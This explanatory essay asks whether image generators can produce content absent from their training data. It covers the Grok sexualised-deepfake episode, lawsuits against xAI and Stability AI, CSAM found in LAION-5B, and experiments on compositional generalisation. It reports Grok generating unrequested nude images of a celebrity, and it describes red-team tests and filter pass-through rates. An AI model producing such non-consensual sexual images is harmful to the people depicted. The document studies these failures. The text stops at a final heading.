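# Whether a generative model can produce content absent from its training data, and who is to blame for what it produces

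## What "absent from the training data" means, and how a model comes to produce an output

A generative model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large collection of text or images, called its training data, and then produces new text or images on request. Such programs can draw things that no one has drawn before, but they can also produce material that harms people. When they do, people tend to argue about where the material came from and who is to blame for it.

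One such argument was over Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI develops and that also answers users on the social network X. On 23 and 24 December 2025, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), xAI introduced a button that let people edit images on X, including other users' images. Many users soon asked Grok to sexualise photographs of real women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online hate, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, more than 23,000 of them of children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* explains that the group found 12,995 sexualised images in a random sample of 20,000 and applied that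 65% share to a total of 4.6 million images. Its count included people in swimwear. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted only images of women and put the number at 1.8 million or more over nine days. xAI imposed restrictions on 8 January and again on 14 January.

Some people concluded that Grok must have learned from such material. A class action described in CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* accuses xAI of training on real child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a term that many legal systems define to include realistic generated images. Others blamed the people who typed the requests. *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (Belanger, 2026) reports a warning from X's safety team that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences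 as someone who uploads it.

One reaction attributes the output entirely to the training data, and the other entirely to the request. Several stages lie between the two, and somebody makes a choice at each one. A harmless picture of a blue horse wearing glasses can show how these stages work.

### From training data to finished picture

Developers and data workers begin by collecting and cleaning examples, a stage that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, calls data curation. A developer might have a billion captioned images, including many of horses and many others of blue objects or people in glasses. If the developer wants no pictures of animals in glasses, it can use data filtering, the removal of chosen material before training. It runs a classifier, a program that sorts images by what they depict, and drops whatever the classifier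 flags. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers the image generator in ChatGPT, describes classifiers that "help prevent or reduce" the use of harmful content, including sexual material involving minors. Filtering can reduce unwanted material without eliminating it. If one image in ten thousand belongs to the unwanted category, a billion images contain 100,000 of them, and a classifier that catches 99% leaves 1,000 behind.

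The developer then begins pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. It runs the examples through a network of simple connected units, and whenever the network's output misses its target, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, known as weights. Aurora, the image model that xAI put into Grok in December 2024 and replaced in July 2025, learned this way to predict the next token, a small piece of text or image. xAI trained it on "billions of examples from the internet", according to the company's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024). In an image network, the first layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into objects. Pretraining could thus leave a network with patterns for the outline of a horse, the colour blue and the way glasses sit on a face. The developer picks the data and the training target, but nobody approves the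 resulting patterns one by one. The trained network is a very long list of numbers, not an archive of pictures, although a model sometimes stores a training item so closely that it can reproduce all or part of it, which researchers call memorisation.

A company can put its name on a product without having done any of this. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada notes that when Grok first offered image generation, in August 2024, it relied on another company's model.

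In post-training, the developer shapes how the model responds, for example by training it further on selected examples, or by rewarding outputs that human raters prefer and penalising ones they dislike. If raters kept marking down oddly coloured animals, the model would become more likely to produce brown horses. The developer can also train the model to refuse such requests. Anyone who has the weights can then fine-tune the model, training it on a small set of their own examples to counteract the developer's changes.

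Once a model is part of a product, the company that runs it usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users seldom see, such as "Draw animals only in natural colours". Such an instruction takes one sentence to write and a moment to change, whereas retraining may take weeks. xAI published Grok's system prompts, and *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) relays a passage that the plaintiffs in one case rely on, which said that unless its stated policies provided otherwise, Grok had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". The passage is good evidence of what the company was prepared to permit, but weaker evidence about the images themselves, because measuring its effect on them would require running the same requests with and without it.

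The user becomes involved only at this stage. The prompt is everything the user supplies, including any photograph or text for the model to change. "A blue horse wearing glasses" specifies the subject but not the breed, the shade of blue, the frames or the background. The model fills in these details differently on each attempt. An X user defended Grok by comparing it to a pen, which does not decide what gets written. Belanger objects that a pen writes what its holder intends, while an image generator returns different pictures for the same words.

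Filters check what goes into the model and what comes out. At OpenAI, a language model can refuse a request before it reaches the image generator. A separate monitoring model can block the text or any uploaded image, and it inspects the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI tested this system with prompts that its staff had designed to produce forbidden images. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst as the image model, 77.0% of the prompts ended in a harmless picture, 21.9% in a block and 1.09% in a forbidden picture that the filters would have let through. For sexual content, 10.4% ended in a harmless picture, 89.1% in a block and 0.52% in a forbidden picture that would have got through. These percentages measure the model and its filters together, so they don't show what the model would have drawn when a check stopped a request before generation.

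Who controls each stage depends on where the model runs. In a hosted service, companies control everything except the prompt. If a model is open-weight, meaning its trained parameters are public, whoever downloads it controls the later stages, and the developer cannot recall it.

| Stage | Hosted service | Open-weight model on a private computer |
|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Developer of the model | Developer of the model |
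| Pretraining | Developer of the model | Developer of the model |
| Post-training | Developer of the model | Developer, then anyone who fine-tunes it |
| System prompt | Developer or deploying company | Whoever runs the model |
| Prompt | User | User |
| Filters | Developer or deploying company | Whoever runs the model, if they want any |

xAI develops the Grok model and operates the @Grok account, the app and the website, while X Corp. provides the version of the chatbot inside X.

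### Four senses of "absent"

Two people who disagree about whether the picture of the horse on the screen was "in the training data" may mean different things by that phrase.

The claim might mean that the training images included no copy of this exact picture, with this horse against this background. This is normally true of generated pictures, and memorisation is the exception. We can conclude very little from it alone, because the training images may have included thousands of similar pictures.

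A stronger claim is that the training data contained nothing from a whole category, such as pictures of animals in glasses, rather than just lacking one particular image or text. Data filtering aims for this kind of absence, and people usually mean a category when they say that a model "must have been trained on" something. But the boundaries of a category are unclear. A developer who removes pictures of animals in glasses has to decide whether a cartoon dog in ski goggles counts, and a classifier will label thousands of such cases without human review.

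Alternatively, only the combination of concepts may be missing. The training data contains horses, blue things and glasses, perhaps even a few blue horses, but never all three together. A model that still draws a blue horse with glasses has performed composition, which means combining learned concepts that never appeared together in training.

In the most demanding sense, "absent" means that the training data lacks one of the component concepts. For example, the training images might include no horse at all, not even on a carousel or in the background of a battle painting. The model would then have to get the shape of a horse from other images, such as those of donkeys and zebras, or from any description in the captions or the prompt.

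Most confusion arises over categories, because removing one can remove either a combination or a component. Removing every picture of an animal in glasses removes only a combination, since animals and glasses still appear separately in other pictures. If every horse is removed, a component is missing. "We removed that category from the training data" is true in both cases, so a listener can infer little from it about what the model can still draw without knowing which parts of the category remain in other pictures.

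The same distinction affects filters. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that its safeguards include hash lists, which are collections of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Each fingerprint identifies an exact item, but a newly generated abuse image belongs to the category without matching anything on the list, so catching it requires a classifier that analyzes content.

It is also hard for outsiders to establish that something was absent from the training data. To advertise Aurora, xAI displayed an "origami Cybertruck", a folded-paper version of an electric pickup. Billions of images from the internet could easily include a photograph of one folded by a hobbyist, so the output may not be the clear case of composition it appears to be. Only someone with access to the collection could check, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that transparency about training data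 is limited and inconsistent. Researchers can therefore firmly claim that something was absent only if they have built or searched the training set for that purpose.

### Edited photographs

Now suppose the user uploads a photograph of her own brown mare and asks the model to give the horse a blue coat and glasses. The training data contain no picture of this mare, but the model does not need one, because the photograph shows the mare's markings and the shape of her head. The model has to preserve those features and add a blue coat with realistic lighting and a pair of glasses at the right angle. A faithful likeness is therefore not evidence that the developer trained on pictures of the mare. The blue coat and glasses do draw on what the model learned, unless the user supplied those too.

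The Grok images that caused the outcry were largely edits of this sort. Grok Imagine, the model that replaced Aurora in July 2025, was better at keeping the face in the source photograph, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. A recognisable victim in an output therefore points to the photograph that a user supplied or selected, and the question about training is where the model learned what it added. The three-million estimate doesn't settle that question, because ordinary fashion and holiday photographs show plenty of swimwear, so an image can fall within the count whether or not the developer trained on anything explicit or illegal.

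### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and who is responsible

A model's ability is what it can produce under some prompt, and its disposition is what it tends to produce under ordinary prompts. A model may draw a blue horse in glasses flawlessly on request but never draw one for a person who asks only for a horse. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a single model, similarly separates capabilities, the tasks a model can complete, from propensities, the behaviours it may exhibit while completing them. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) expresses the difference mathematically. In the standard formula for ability, more ability never lowers the chance of success at a task. A propensity such as an appetite for risk can be too strong as well as too weak, so the formula for propensities has both an upper and a lower bound. When the upper bound has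 no effect, this formula reduces to the standard one.

Grok provides examples of both. Belanger recalls that in August 2025 it generated nude images of a celebrity without being asked for them, which is a matter of disposition and hard to blame on the user. The other example is the change in its output on X in January 2026. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found people in minimal attire in around half of a sample of 20,000 images from the last week of December and New Year's Day. By 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%. The Canadian commissioner lists blocks, better classifiers and a limit to paying subscribers as the measures taken in that period, but does not mention retraining. So the model's ability probably stayed the same while its output on X changed, and AI Forensics found that the website and app could still produce far more explicit images. Part of the fall may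 reflect the change in who could request images.

Responsibility can be causal or moral. Everyone whose acts made a difference to the output is causally responsible for it, and for a single image that can include the user, the people who chose the training data and the company that set the filters. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which depends on what each of them knew, intended and could have prevented. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament who is suing xAI over images of herself, calls Grok's ability to produce such images "a design choice by its creators" in Computer Weekly's *Lucie Audibert, solicitor in MP Jess Asato’s Grok case*. This accusation against the developer would apply even if the training data had contained nothing objectionable.

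Legal responsibility is whatever a statute or a court assigns, and it may not match the other two. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that xAI has sued a user while defending itself against suits claiming that the company is responsible. xAI and X Corp. told the Canadian commissioner that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. The commissioner still held the companies accountable under privacy law because they had developed, deployed and hosted the tool and offered it in the course of business.

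## The view that an output shows what the model was trained on

People who blame the training data reason backwards, from the picture on the screen to the collection behind it. Written out in steps, their argument runs as follows:

1. A generative model learns to produce things like the examples in its training data.
2. This model produces a certain category of content.
3. So its training data contained that category.
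4. The developer chose the training data.
5. So the developer is to blame for the output.

Lawyers for people harmed by generated images come close to stating this view in full. Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in March 2026. In Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), their lawyers write that a model "draws upon its training data to create the new content". They call the result "the model's own creation" because the user writes the prompt but directs none of the steps that follow.

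Some developers accept part of this reasoning. In December 2023, Stability AI, the London company behind the Stable Diffusion image generators, defended its filtering of training data by saying that removing unsafe content beforehand "can help to prevent the model from generating unsafe content" (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023, *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*). If removing the material prevents the output, the output is a sign that the material was left in. Google withheld its Imagen model from the public in 2022 after an audit of a dataset used to train it found pornography and racist slurs.

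The first step has a sound technical basis. The simplest kind of pretraining makes the model as likely as possible to produce the training examples. Because probabilities add up to one, raising the probability of images like the training examples lowers the probability of everything else. A model trained only on photographs of horses will almost never produce a teapot. But a model that gave all its probability to the exact training images could only make copies, and developers want new pictures. A useful model therefore gives some probability to images outside its training data. If those images are only close variants of the training examples, step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. If they also include new combinations of what the examples show, step 3 may be false.

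### The allegations against xAI

On 2 January 2026 a South Carolina woman posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on X. The next day she found that Grok had turned it into a picture of her in a bikini at another user's request and posted it publicly. X took three days to remove it. She sued as Jane Doe on 23 January in *Doe v. X.AI* (5:26-cv-00772), on behalf of everyone in the United States whom Grok had depicted in this way.

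In three short paragraphs, Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI and Google filter sexual and abusive material out of their training data, which "reduces their propensity to generate sexual imagery", and that xAI did not filter to the industry's standard. It claims that if xAI had done so, the deepfakes "would never have been created".

The second claim is much stronger than the first, since a model with a weaker tendency to make sexual images may still make one for a user who asks. Doe's likeness came from the photograph she had posted, and a filter for sexual and abusive material would probably leave most pictures of people in swimwear in the training data. Better filtering might therefore have prevented images more explicit than hers without preventing hers.

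Her lawyers make the same claim, in the same words, about three other safeguards: filters on prompts, classifiers that inspect finished images, and red teaming, in which a developer hires outsiders to try to defeat its protections before release. They say any one of the four would have prevented the harm, so her case doesn't depend on filtering. Of the eleven causes of action Hendrix counts in the complaint, one, for defective design, depends on whether xAI could feasibly have built a safer product. A court could decide that without knowing what was in the training data.

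xAI answered a request for comment with an automatic email reading "Legacy Media Lies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). The plaintiffs amended their complaint in the spring. In July the judge let them keep their names secret over xAI's objection, as Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports, and in late September he declined to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Neither ruling concerns what xAI trained Grok on, so the claim about filtering remains an allegation.

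A different Jane Doe sued xAI in San Jose on 26 August 2026. She is a survivor of childhood sexual abuse, and images of that abuse have circulated online since the early 2000s. Her lawyers allege that xAI trained Grok on those images and that Grok then generated new ones of her. They also argue that each abusive image Grok posted went back into the model, because xAI's policy is that anything people post publicly on X and anything Grok generates may become training data. Gizmodo's *Grok Not Only Generates Child Porn but Was Also Trained On It* describes this as the first suit to accuse xAI of such training.

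A policy that permits xAI to train on a post does not establish that xAI did so. A scan may have removed the image first. The lawyers use a conditional in one sentence: "If such material entered training, its influence likely will persist". The loop also cannot explain the first abusive image, because Grok had to generate it before xAI could train on it. At most, the loop could make later versions of the model produce such images more readily.

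The allegation that Grok depicted this particular woman may be better evidence. The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026) reports her lawyers' claim that the generated material was identified by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which runs Canada's hotline for reporting online child exploitation. If Grok drew a recognisable likeness of her without a photograph to work from, it must have learned her appearance from somewhere. But if a user uploaded an old image, the likeness came from the upload. CyberScoop reports that the suit also alleges that digital fingerprints of the known abuse images have turned up in deepfakes made with Grok. Such a match would mean that the new picture closely follows an old one, but either an upload or memorisation could explain that. xAI's records of what users submitted could help to settle the question, as could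 methods for proving that a developer trained on a particular item.

xAI did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment on the suit, and no ruling on its claims has been reported. In January, months before the suit, Musk had disputed the second step of the argument rather than the third, writing that he was "not aware of any naked underage images" from Grok.

### Stability AI and the LAION-5B dataset

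In July 2026 the lawyers for the Tennessee teenagers added two more plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI. They allege that the company released Stable Diffusion 1.0 as an open-weight model knowing that its training data included CSAM, according to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*. They also allege that Stability AI strengthened the protections in version 2.0, then weakened them again because users complained. The lawyers say that the application one perpetrator used on the teenagers' photographs relied on Stability AI's tools. These claims are also unproved. Neither company responded to WHYY's request for comment, according to its report *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*.

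Differences between versions of the model give some support to the argument from outputs to data. Stability AI said in 2022 that it had filtered sexual content from the training data for version 2. WHYY cites a research paper that found a higher proportion of sexual content in a later version's output than in version 2's, which is consistent with the argument. But a company changes many things between versions, and people who want sexual images may avoid a model that makes them badly, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

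The lawyers also wrote in their original complaint that a model able to make sexualised images of adults "cannot be prevented from creating CSAM of minors". If so, a model can produce CSAM without having been trained on any, and such an output reveals little about whether CSAM was in the training data. The claim may still help the lawyers in court, because it implies that a company selling a model that can make sexualised images of adults should have expected it to be able to make CSAM.

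Their allegation about version 1.0 has a different basis, a search of the dataset itself. LAION, a German nonprofit, had published LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion links to captioned images on the web. Developers used parts of it to train the early versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, published the results in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023).

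The researchers could not lawfully search through such images themselves, so they used digital fingerprints to identify them. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that they started with the links LAION's classifier had rated most likely to be sexual. Microsoft's PhotoDNA service compared those images with known CSAM, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches. The team then used the dataset's numerical descriptions of the confirmed images to find hundreds of thousands of similar images to scan. They found more than 3,200 suspected images and validated 1,008 as CSAM or likely CSAM.

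LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. It had compared its records with about 16 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations and with Thiel's list, and removed 2,236 links, about one in 2.6 million, including the 1,008 (LAION, 2024). Cleaning the dataset could not change the models that people had already downloaded, and an official at the Canadian centre said an early version of Stable Diffusion could not be taken back.

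LAION and Thiel disagree about the total. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, because many of the links probably no longer work. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true figure could be two to five times what he had found. Dead links matter little to the question of what a model learned, since a developer may have downloaded an image for training before it vanished from the web. The lists of fingerprints also cover only images that child-protection organisations already knew about.

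In this case, step 3 of the argument reached a true conclusion. But people had seen these models produce abusive images well before the search, and O'Brien and Hadero write that anti-abuse researchers had thought the tools were combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from harmless photographs of children. The search showed them that the data also contained abuse images, but it could not establish how much those images had contributed to the output. That would require a second model trained without them. Thiel attributes the early models' ability to produce such output to a combination of the CSAM, the other images of children and the adult sexual images, and describes the models as "really good at combining concepts".

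The history of LAION-5B also complicates step 4, because several organisations helped choose the data. Common Crawl collected the web pages, LAION selected links from them, and model developers decided which of those links to use. Common Crawl's director said it was up to LAION to scan what it took. LAION replied to its critics that a small nonprofit could not clean up the public web alone. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* reports that Stability AI told Bloomberg it had filtered the LAION data before training, while Thiel says the first models learned from a broad selection that included the material rated as sexual.

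Thiel faults LAION for relying on its own keywords and classifier when child-protection organisations could have helped it remove all the known images. Thiel also faults the developers for then choosing to train on sexual material and pictures of children together. This division of blame seems fair, because a developer still decides whether to use someone else's collection, and can scan it first.

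### How much an output reveals

Outputs can be evidence about training data without being proof, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes it possible to work out how strong that evidence is. Take the odds that the category was in the data, as they stood before anyone saw the output. Then multiply them by this ratio:

*probability of the output if the category was in the data ÷ probability of the output if it was not*

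The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the odds that a category was in the training data start out even, and a model trained on the category produces it in testing with probability 0.95. Suppose also that a model not trained on it still produces it with probability 0.80, by combining other things from its training data. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, and the output raises the probability that the category was in the data from 0.50 to only 0.54. If a model not trained on the category instead produces it with probability 0.05, the ratio is 19 and the probability rises to 0.95.

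| Probability of the output without examples in the data | Probability of presence, starting from 0.50 | Probability of presence, starting from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Both sides can agree that a model trained on many examples of a category will produce it. They disagree about how often a model does so without examples, and examining the output more closely won't settle that. Researchers have to train models on data with and without the category and compare them. Such evidence was scarce for a long time. CISPA, a German research centre, quotes the researcher Cretu as saying of proposals to filter out images of children that there was "little evidence showing whether such approaches actually work".

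Someone can be right about the training data for reasons that have little to do with the output, as the last column of the table shows. Adult nudity is common on the internet, so anyone who knows that a developer collected billions of images from the web and filtered them lightly should already expect the collection to include some. In the top row, seeing the model produce adult nudity raises the probability that the data contains it by only one percentage point.

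A failure to produce the category can be more informative than a success. With the numbers in the top row, a model trained on the category fails with probability 0.05, and a model not trained on it fails with probability 0.20. A failure therefore lowers the probability that the category was in the training data from 0.50 to 0.20, while a success raises it only to 0.54. This holds only for tests of the model alone, without refusals or filters.

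What we can infer about the training data also depends on how narrowly we describe the output. A picture of a person in swimwear, like the one in the January case, is almost no evidence about whether xAI's data included sexual images. But a model would be very unlikely to produce a faithful likeness of a private individual without an uploaded photograph unless its training data included pictures of her. The August plaintiff's claim, if true, would therefore support an inference that the January plaintiff's picture cannot.

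Unrequested content may also reveal more about a model's training than requested content does. Thiel says that models built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 sometimes produce nudity even when the user asks for clothed people. This seems unlikely unless the model saw many sexual images somewhere in its training. But those images may not have been in the original developer's data, because hobbyists had fine-tuned many of these models, mostly to make them better at producing explicit content.

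### Using the material and producing the output

Under step 5, the developer is to blame for the output, but much of the anger in these cases is about the training. A company that trains on CSAM downloads recordings of real abuse and puts them to commercial use. This wrongs the children in those recordings even if the model never produces a sexual image. A harmful output wrongs the person it depicts, even if every training image was lawful. The January plaintiff complains only of an output, while the August plaintiff complains of both the training and an output. One of the August plaintiff's lawyers, Margaret Mabie, listed possessing, producing and distributing CSAM as separate crimes before alleging that xAI "did all three".

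The law on the first wrong was unsettled when Thiel published his findings. He told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full LAION-5B dataset "absolutely" had CSAM, unless they had taken extraordinary measures to prevent it. But he also told Hendrix that possession laws usually deal with something more intentional than a thousand images among nearly six billion, and that nobody was quite sure how they applied. His report also objected to using even harmless photographs of children without their families' consent. That objection concerns permission, so no output could prove or refute it.

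The two wrongs also call for different remedies. The August plaintiff has asked the court to order the destruction of any illegal material that xAI holds. Deleting a dataset does not remove what a model has already learned from it, and Thiel thought that most of the harm lay in the models. A filter that blocked every abusive output would protect the people whom users might target next, but the company would still have used the survivors' images.

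## The view that models combine parts they learned separately

The anti-abuse researchers guessed early on that image generators were combining things they had learned separately. That idea is general and doesn't depend on what was in LAION-5B. If a model can learn the parts of a picture from different sources and combine them on request, step 3 of the argument from outputs to data fails whenever the parts were available separately.

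### How a model learned to draw a small blue triangle

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) ran a controlled experiment with pictures so simple that they could list everything in them. Each picture was 28 pixels square and showed one shape on a blank background. The shape was a circle or a triangle, large or small, and red or blue, which makes eight kinds of picture. The researchers trained a model on 5,000 pictures of four kinds and held out the other four.

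| Kind of picture | In the training data? | Attributes that differ from the nearest training kind |
|---|---|---|
| Large red circle | Yes | 0 |
| Large red triangle | Yes | 0 |
| Small red circle | Yes | 0 |
| Large blue circle | Yes | 0 |
| Small red triangle | No | 1 |
| Large blue triangle | No | 1 |
| Small blue circle | No | 1 |
| Small blue triangle | No | 2 |

Every shape, size and colour appears somewhere in the training data, but the only triangles are large and red, and nothing is both small and blue.

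Okawa's team used a diffusion model, the type behind Stable Diffusion. To train one, developers add random noise to pictures and adjust the network until it can estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses the network to estimate the noise and remove a little of it, until a clean picture remains. The prompt goes into the network at every step and so influences the picture. The team's prompts were three-digit codes for shape, size and colour, so a misunderstood word could not cause a failure.

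The model learned to draw all four held-out kinds, in the order given by the last column of the table. By about the fourth pass through the training data, it could draw roughly the right shapes and sizes. Until about the tenth pass, it coloured most things red, as three of the four training kinds are red. Around the 20th pass, it could draw blue shapes that were one change away from a training kind, and around the 40th, it suddenly began to draw small blue triangles.

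Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness by multiplication. To produce a small blue triangle, a model must get size, colour and shape all right. If it gets each attribute right half the time, independently of the others, it gets all three right one time in eight. At 90% each, it gets all three right 73% of the time. In the experiment, colour delayed the combination, because the model got shape and size right long before it could reliably make a small triangle blue.

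They also give a formula. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of picking up any one skill at each step of training, and a combination needs *n* skills. The probability that the model has all of them after *t* steps is

*P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ*

With *p* at 0.1, the model has a 41% chance of having any given skill after five steps, but only a 7% chance of having all three. After 20 steps, the figures are 88% and 68%. The model needs 7 steps to reach an even chance of having one skill, 15 for three and 26 for ten, so combinations of more skills take longer to learn but remain possible. The formula assumes that the model learns each skill independently and never loses one, which may not hold for a real network.

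Okawa and colleagues also tested what happens when a part is rare. They varied the number of large blue circles, the model's only source of blue, from none to 300. About ten were enough for the model to start colouring other shapes blue. It needed more large red triangles, its only source of triangles, and learned the shape only above a certain threshold. It also needed more examples of the rare part to generate held-out combinations than to generate the kinds it was trained on. The researchers suggest that a developer who cannot remove every example of a sensitive concept may only need to get below its threshold. That is mildly encouraging for data filtering, but a threshold as low as ten would be hard to get below in a collection of billions, and they warn against applying their results directly to large models.

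Models have more trouble separating parts that always appear together in the training data. In another run, the only small shape in the training data was a triangle, and the model drew small triangles when the researchers asked for small circles. Fine-tuning it on a missing combination either failed to fix the error or made the model lose other things it had learned. When the researchers moved to 15,000 photographs of faces, varying gender, smile and hair colour, the order of learning held only partly. The model learned one held-out combination before it had mastered the training ones, which the researchers attribute to the larger number of women in the photographs.

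It can also be hard to tell whether a model has learned a combination. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) found a period in training when a model could produce a combination left out of its training data if researchers adjusted its internal workings, but not yet in response to an ordinary prompt. A developer who tries a few ordinary prompts and doesn't get the combination has therefore learned little about what the model can do.

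### Why diffusion models produce anything new

There is a puzzle behind these results, because a diffusion model that met its training target perfectly would only ever produce copies. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, set out why. At each step, a perfect model would in effect guess which training picture the static had come from, and move the image accordingly:

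*pull on the image = sum over all training pictures of (probability that the static came from that picture) × (direction towards that picture)*

As the image gets closer to one training picture, the probability of that picture rises, which pulls the image closer still, until it becomes an exact copy. The network can therefore produce new pictures only by failing to reach its target.

Kamb and Ganguli trace the failure to two features of convolutional networks, a common design for processing images. These networks calculate the change to each pixel from a small window around it, and they use the same calculation at every position. Each patch of the picture therefore moves toward the training patch it most resembles, which can come from any position in any training picture. The result is a mosaic of patches that fit their neighbours.

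Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. A perfect model could produce only those two. A model with windows three pixels wide can produce any pattern in which every pixel matches the majority colour in its window, and the number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

The theory needs only the training pictures and a window size for each stage, so the researchers could start the theory and a trained network from the same random noise and compare the results. On four collections of small images, the theory accounted for 94% to 96% of the variation in the typical picture from the network it matched best. It also reproduced the networks' error of drawing trousers with three legs. In the late stages the window is less than about five pixels wide, so one region can begin a leg without information about how many legs are elsewhere.

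Many image generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect each other. The figure fell to 77% for a network with attention, compared with 48% for a theory in which the model only copies. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the account to models that build pictures from discrete tokens.

This theory partly supports people who trace outputs to the training data, because in a pure patch mosaic every small piece comes from a training picture and only the arrangement is new. But it cannot explain every output. Okawa's model drew blue triangles, although its training data had blue only on circles and so contained no patch with a blue corner. The model must have learned something about colour that it could apply separately from shape.

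Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, explain how a model could learn rules for larger arrangements from limited data. They generated strings from an artificial grammar in which each symbol expands into a short group of symbols by one of *m* rules, and repeated the expansion for *L* levels. The number of training strings that a diffusion model needed to learn all the rules grew as *m* to the power *L* + 1. With four rules per symbol, three levels, and symbols that expand into pairs, that is roughly 4⁴, or 256, while a single starting symbol can generate 4⁷, or 16,384, different strings. The model can therefore learn the rules from a small fraction of the strings they allow, and then produce the others without having seen them.

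The model learned the rules for neighbouring symbols first. With too little data, it produced strings that were correct over short stretches but wrong as a whole. Favero and colleagues found the same progression in diffusion models trained on web text and photographs. The models' output stayed coherent over longer distances as training went on.

### Combinations that models fail to produce

Each of Okawa's pictures contained one object. Models that do well on single objects often do badly with several. *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one standard test, such models get more than 80% of single-object requests right but often less than 50% of requests for several objects.

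To find out how much of this comes from the training data, the researchers built scenes that varied two properties, each with ten values. One set varied the colours of a sphere and a cube, another varied the colour and number of the spheres, and a third varied a sphere's colour and its direction from a second sphere. The researchers then held out up to 80 of the 100 pairings but kept every individual value in the training data.

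The model did worse on the missing pairings as more of them were held out of training. More training images helped, but did not stop the decline. The model did best on colours, worse on numbers, and worst on directions. A wrong colour was usually similar to the right one, and a wrong count was usually off by one, but wrong directions followed no clear pattern, as if the model had never learned direction as a separate property. In more realistic scenes with ten kinds of object, the model often produced only one kind when asked for two that had never appeared together.

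In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) help to explain when combination works. They trained models on four shapes in eight colours and varied how many of the 32 combinations the models saw. When the models saw three quarters of the combinations, they correctly drew all those left out of training. Showing more combinations helped even when the total number of pictures stayed the same, but adding more pictures of the same combinations did not help. In a related test, a model that saw each shape in about two colours got roughly 40% of the held-out combinations right, and one that saw each shape in six or more got all of them right. The models failed to combine shape with number of objects, however many combinations they saw.

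The models had much more trouble with new parts than with new combinations. Models trained on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels could draw circles with radii up to 24 pixels, but failed from 27. Extra training pictures did not help. This fits the distinction between a missing combination, which a model can often supply, and a missing part, which it can supply only if the part is close to those in its training data.

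The type of model also matters. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, repeated Okawa's test with several designs. Models that predict continuous values, including diffusion models, combined attributes well. A model that picks discrete tokens from a fixed list did much worse, even when it produced the tokens one after another. Leaving out a tenth of the labels during training also made combination unreliable, and captions from the web leave out far more. Farid and colleagues point out that large, varied collections may make up for missing labels.

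These differences affect how strong an output is as evidence of what was in the training data, because the Bayesian calculation depended on how likely a model is to produce a category without examples of it. In these small experiments, that probability can be close to 1 for a single object whose attributes the model has seen in many other pairings, so the output is almost no evidence that the pairing was in the data. The probability is lower for new arrangements of several objects, and close to zero for a component far outside the training range. Changing the clothes on one person in a photograph seems closer to recolouring a triangle than to arranging two objects, so we should expect models to be fairly good at it.

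### Keeping children and adult sexual content apart

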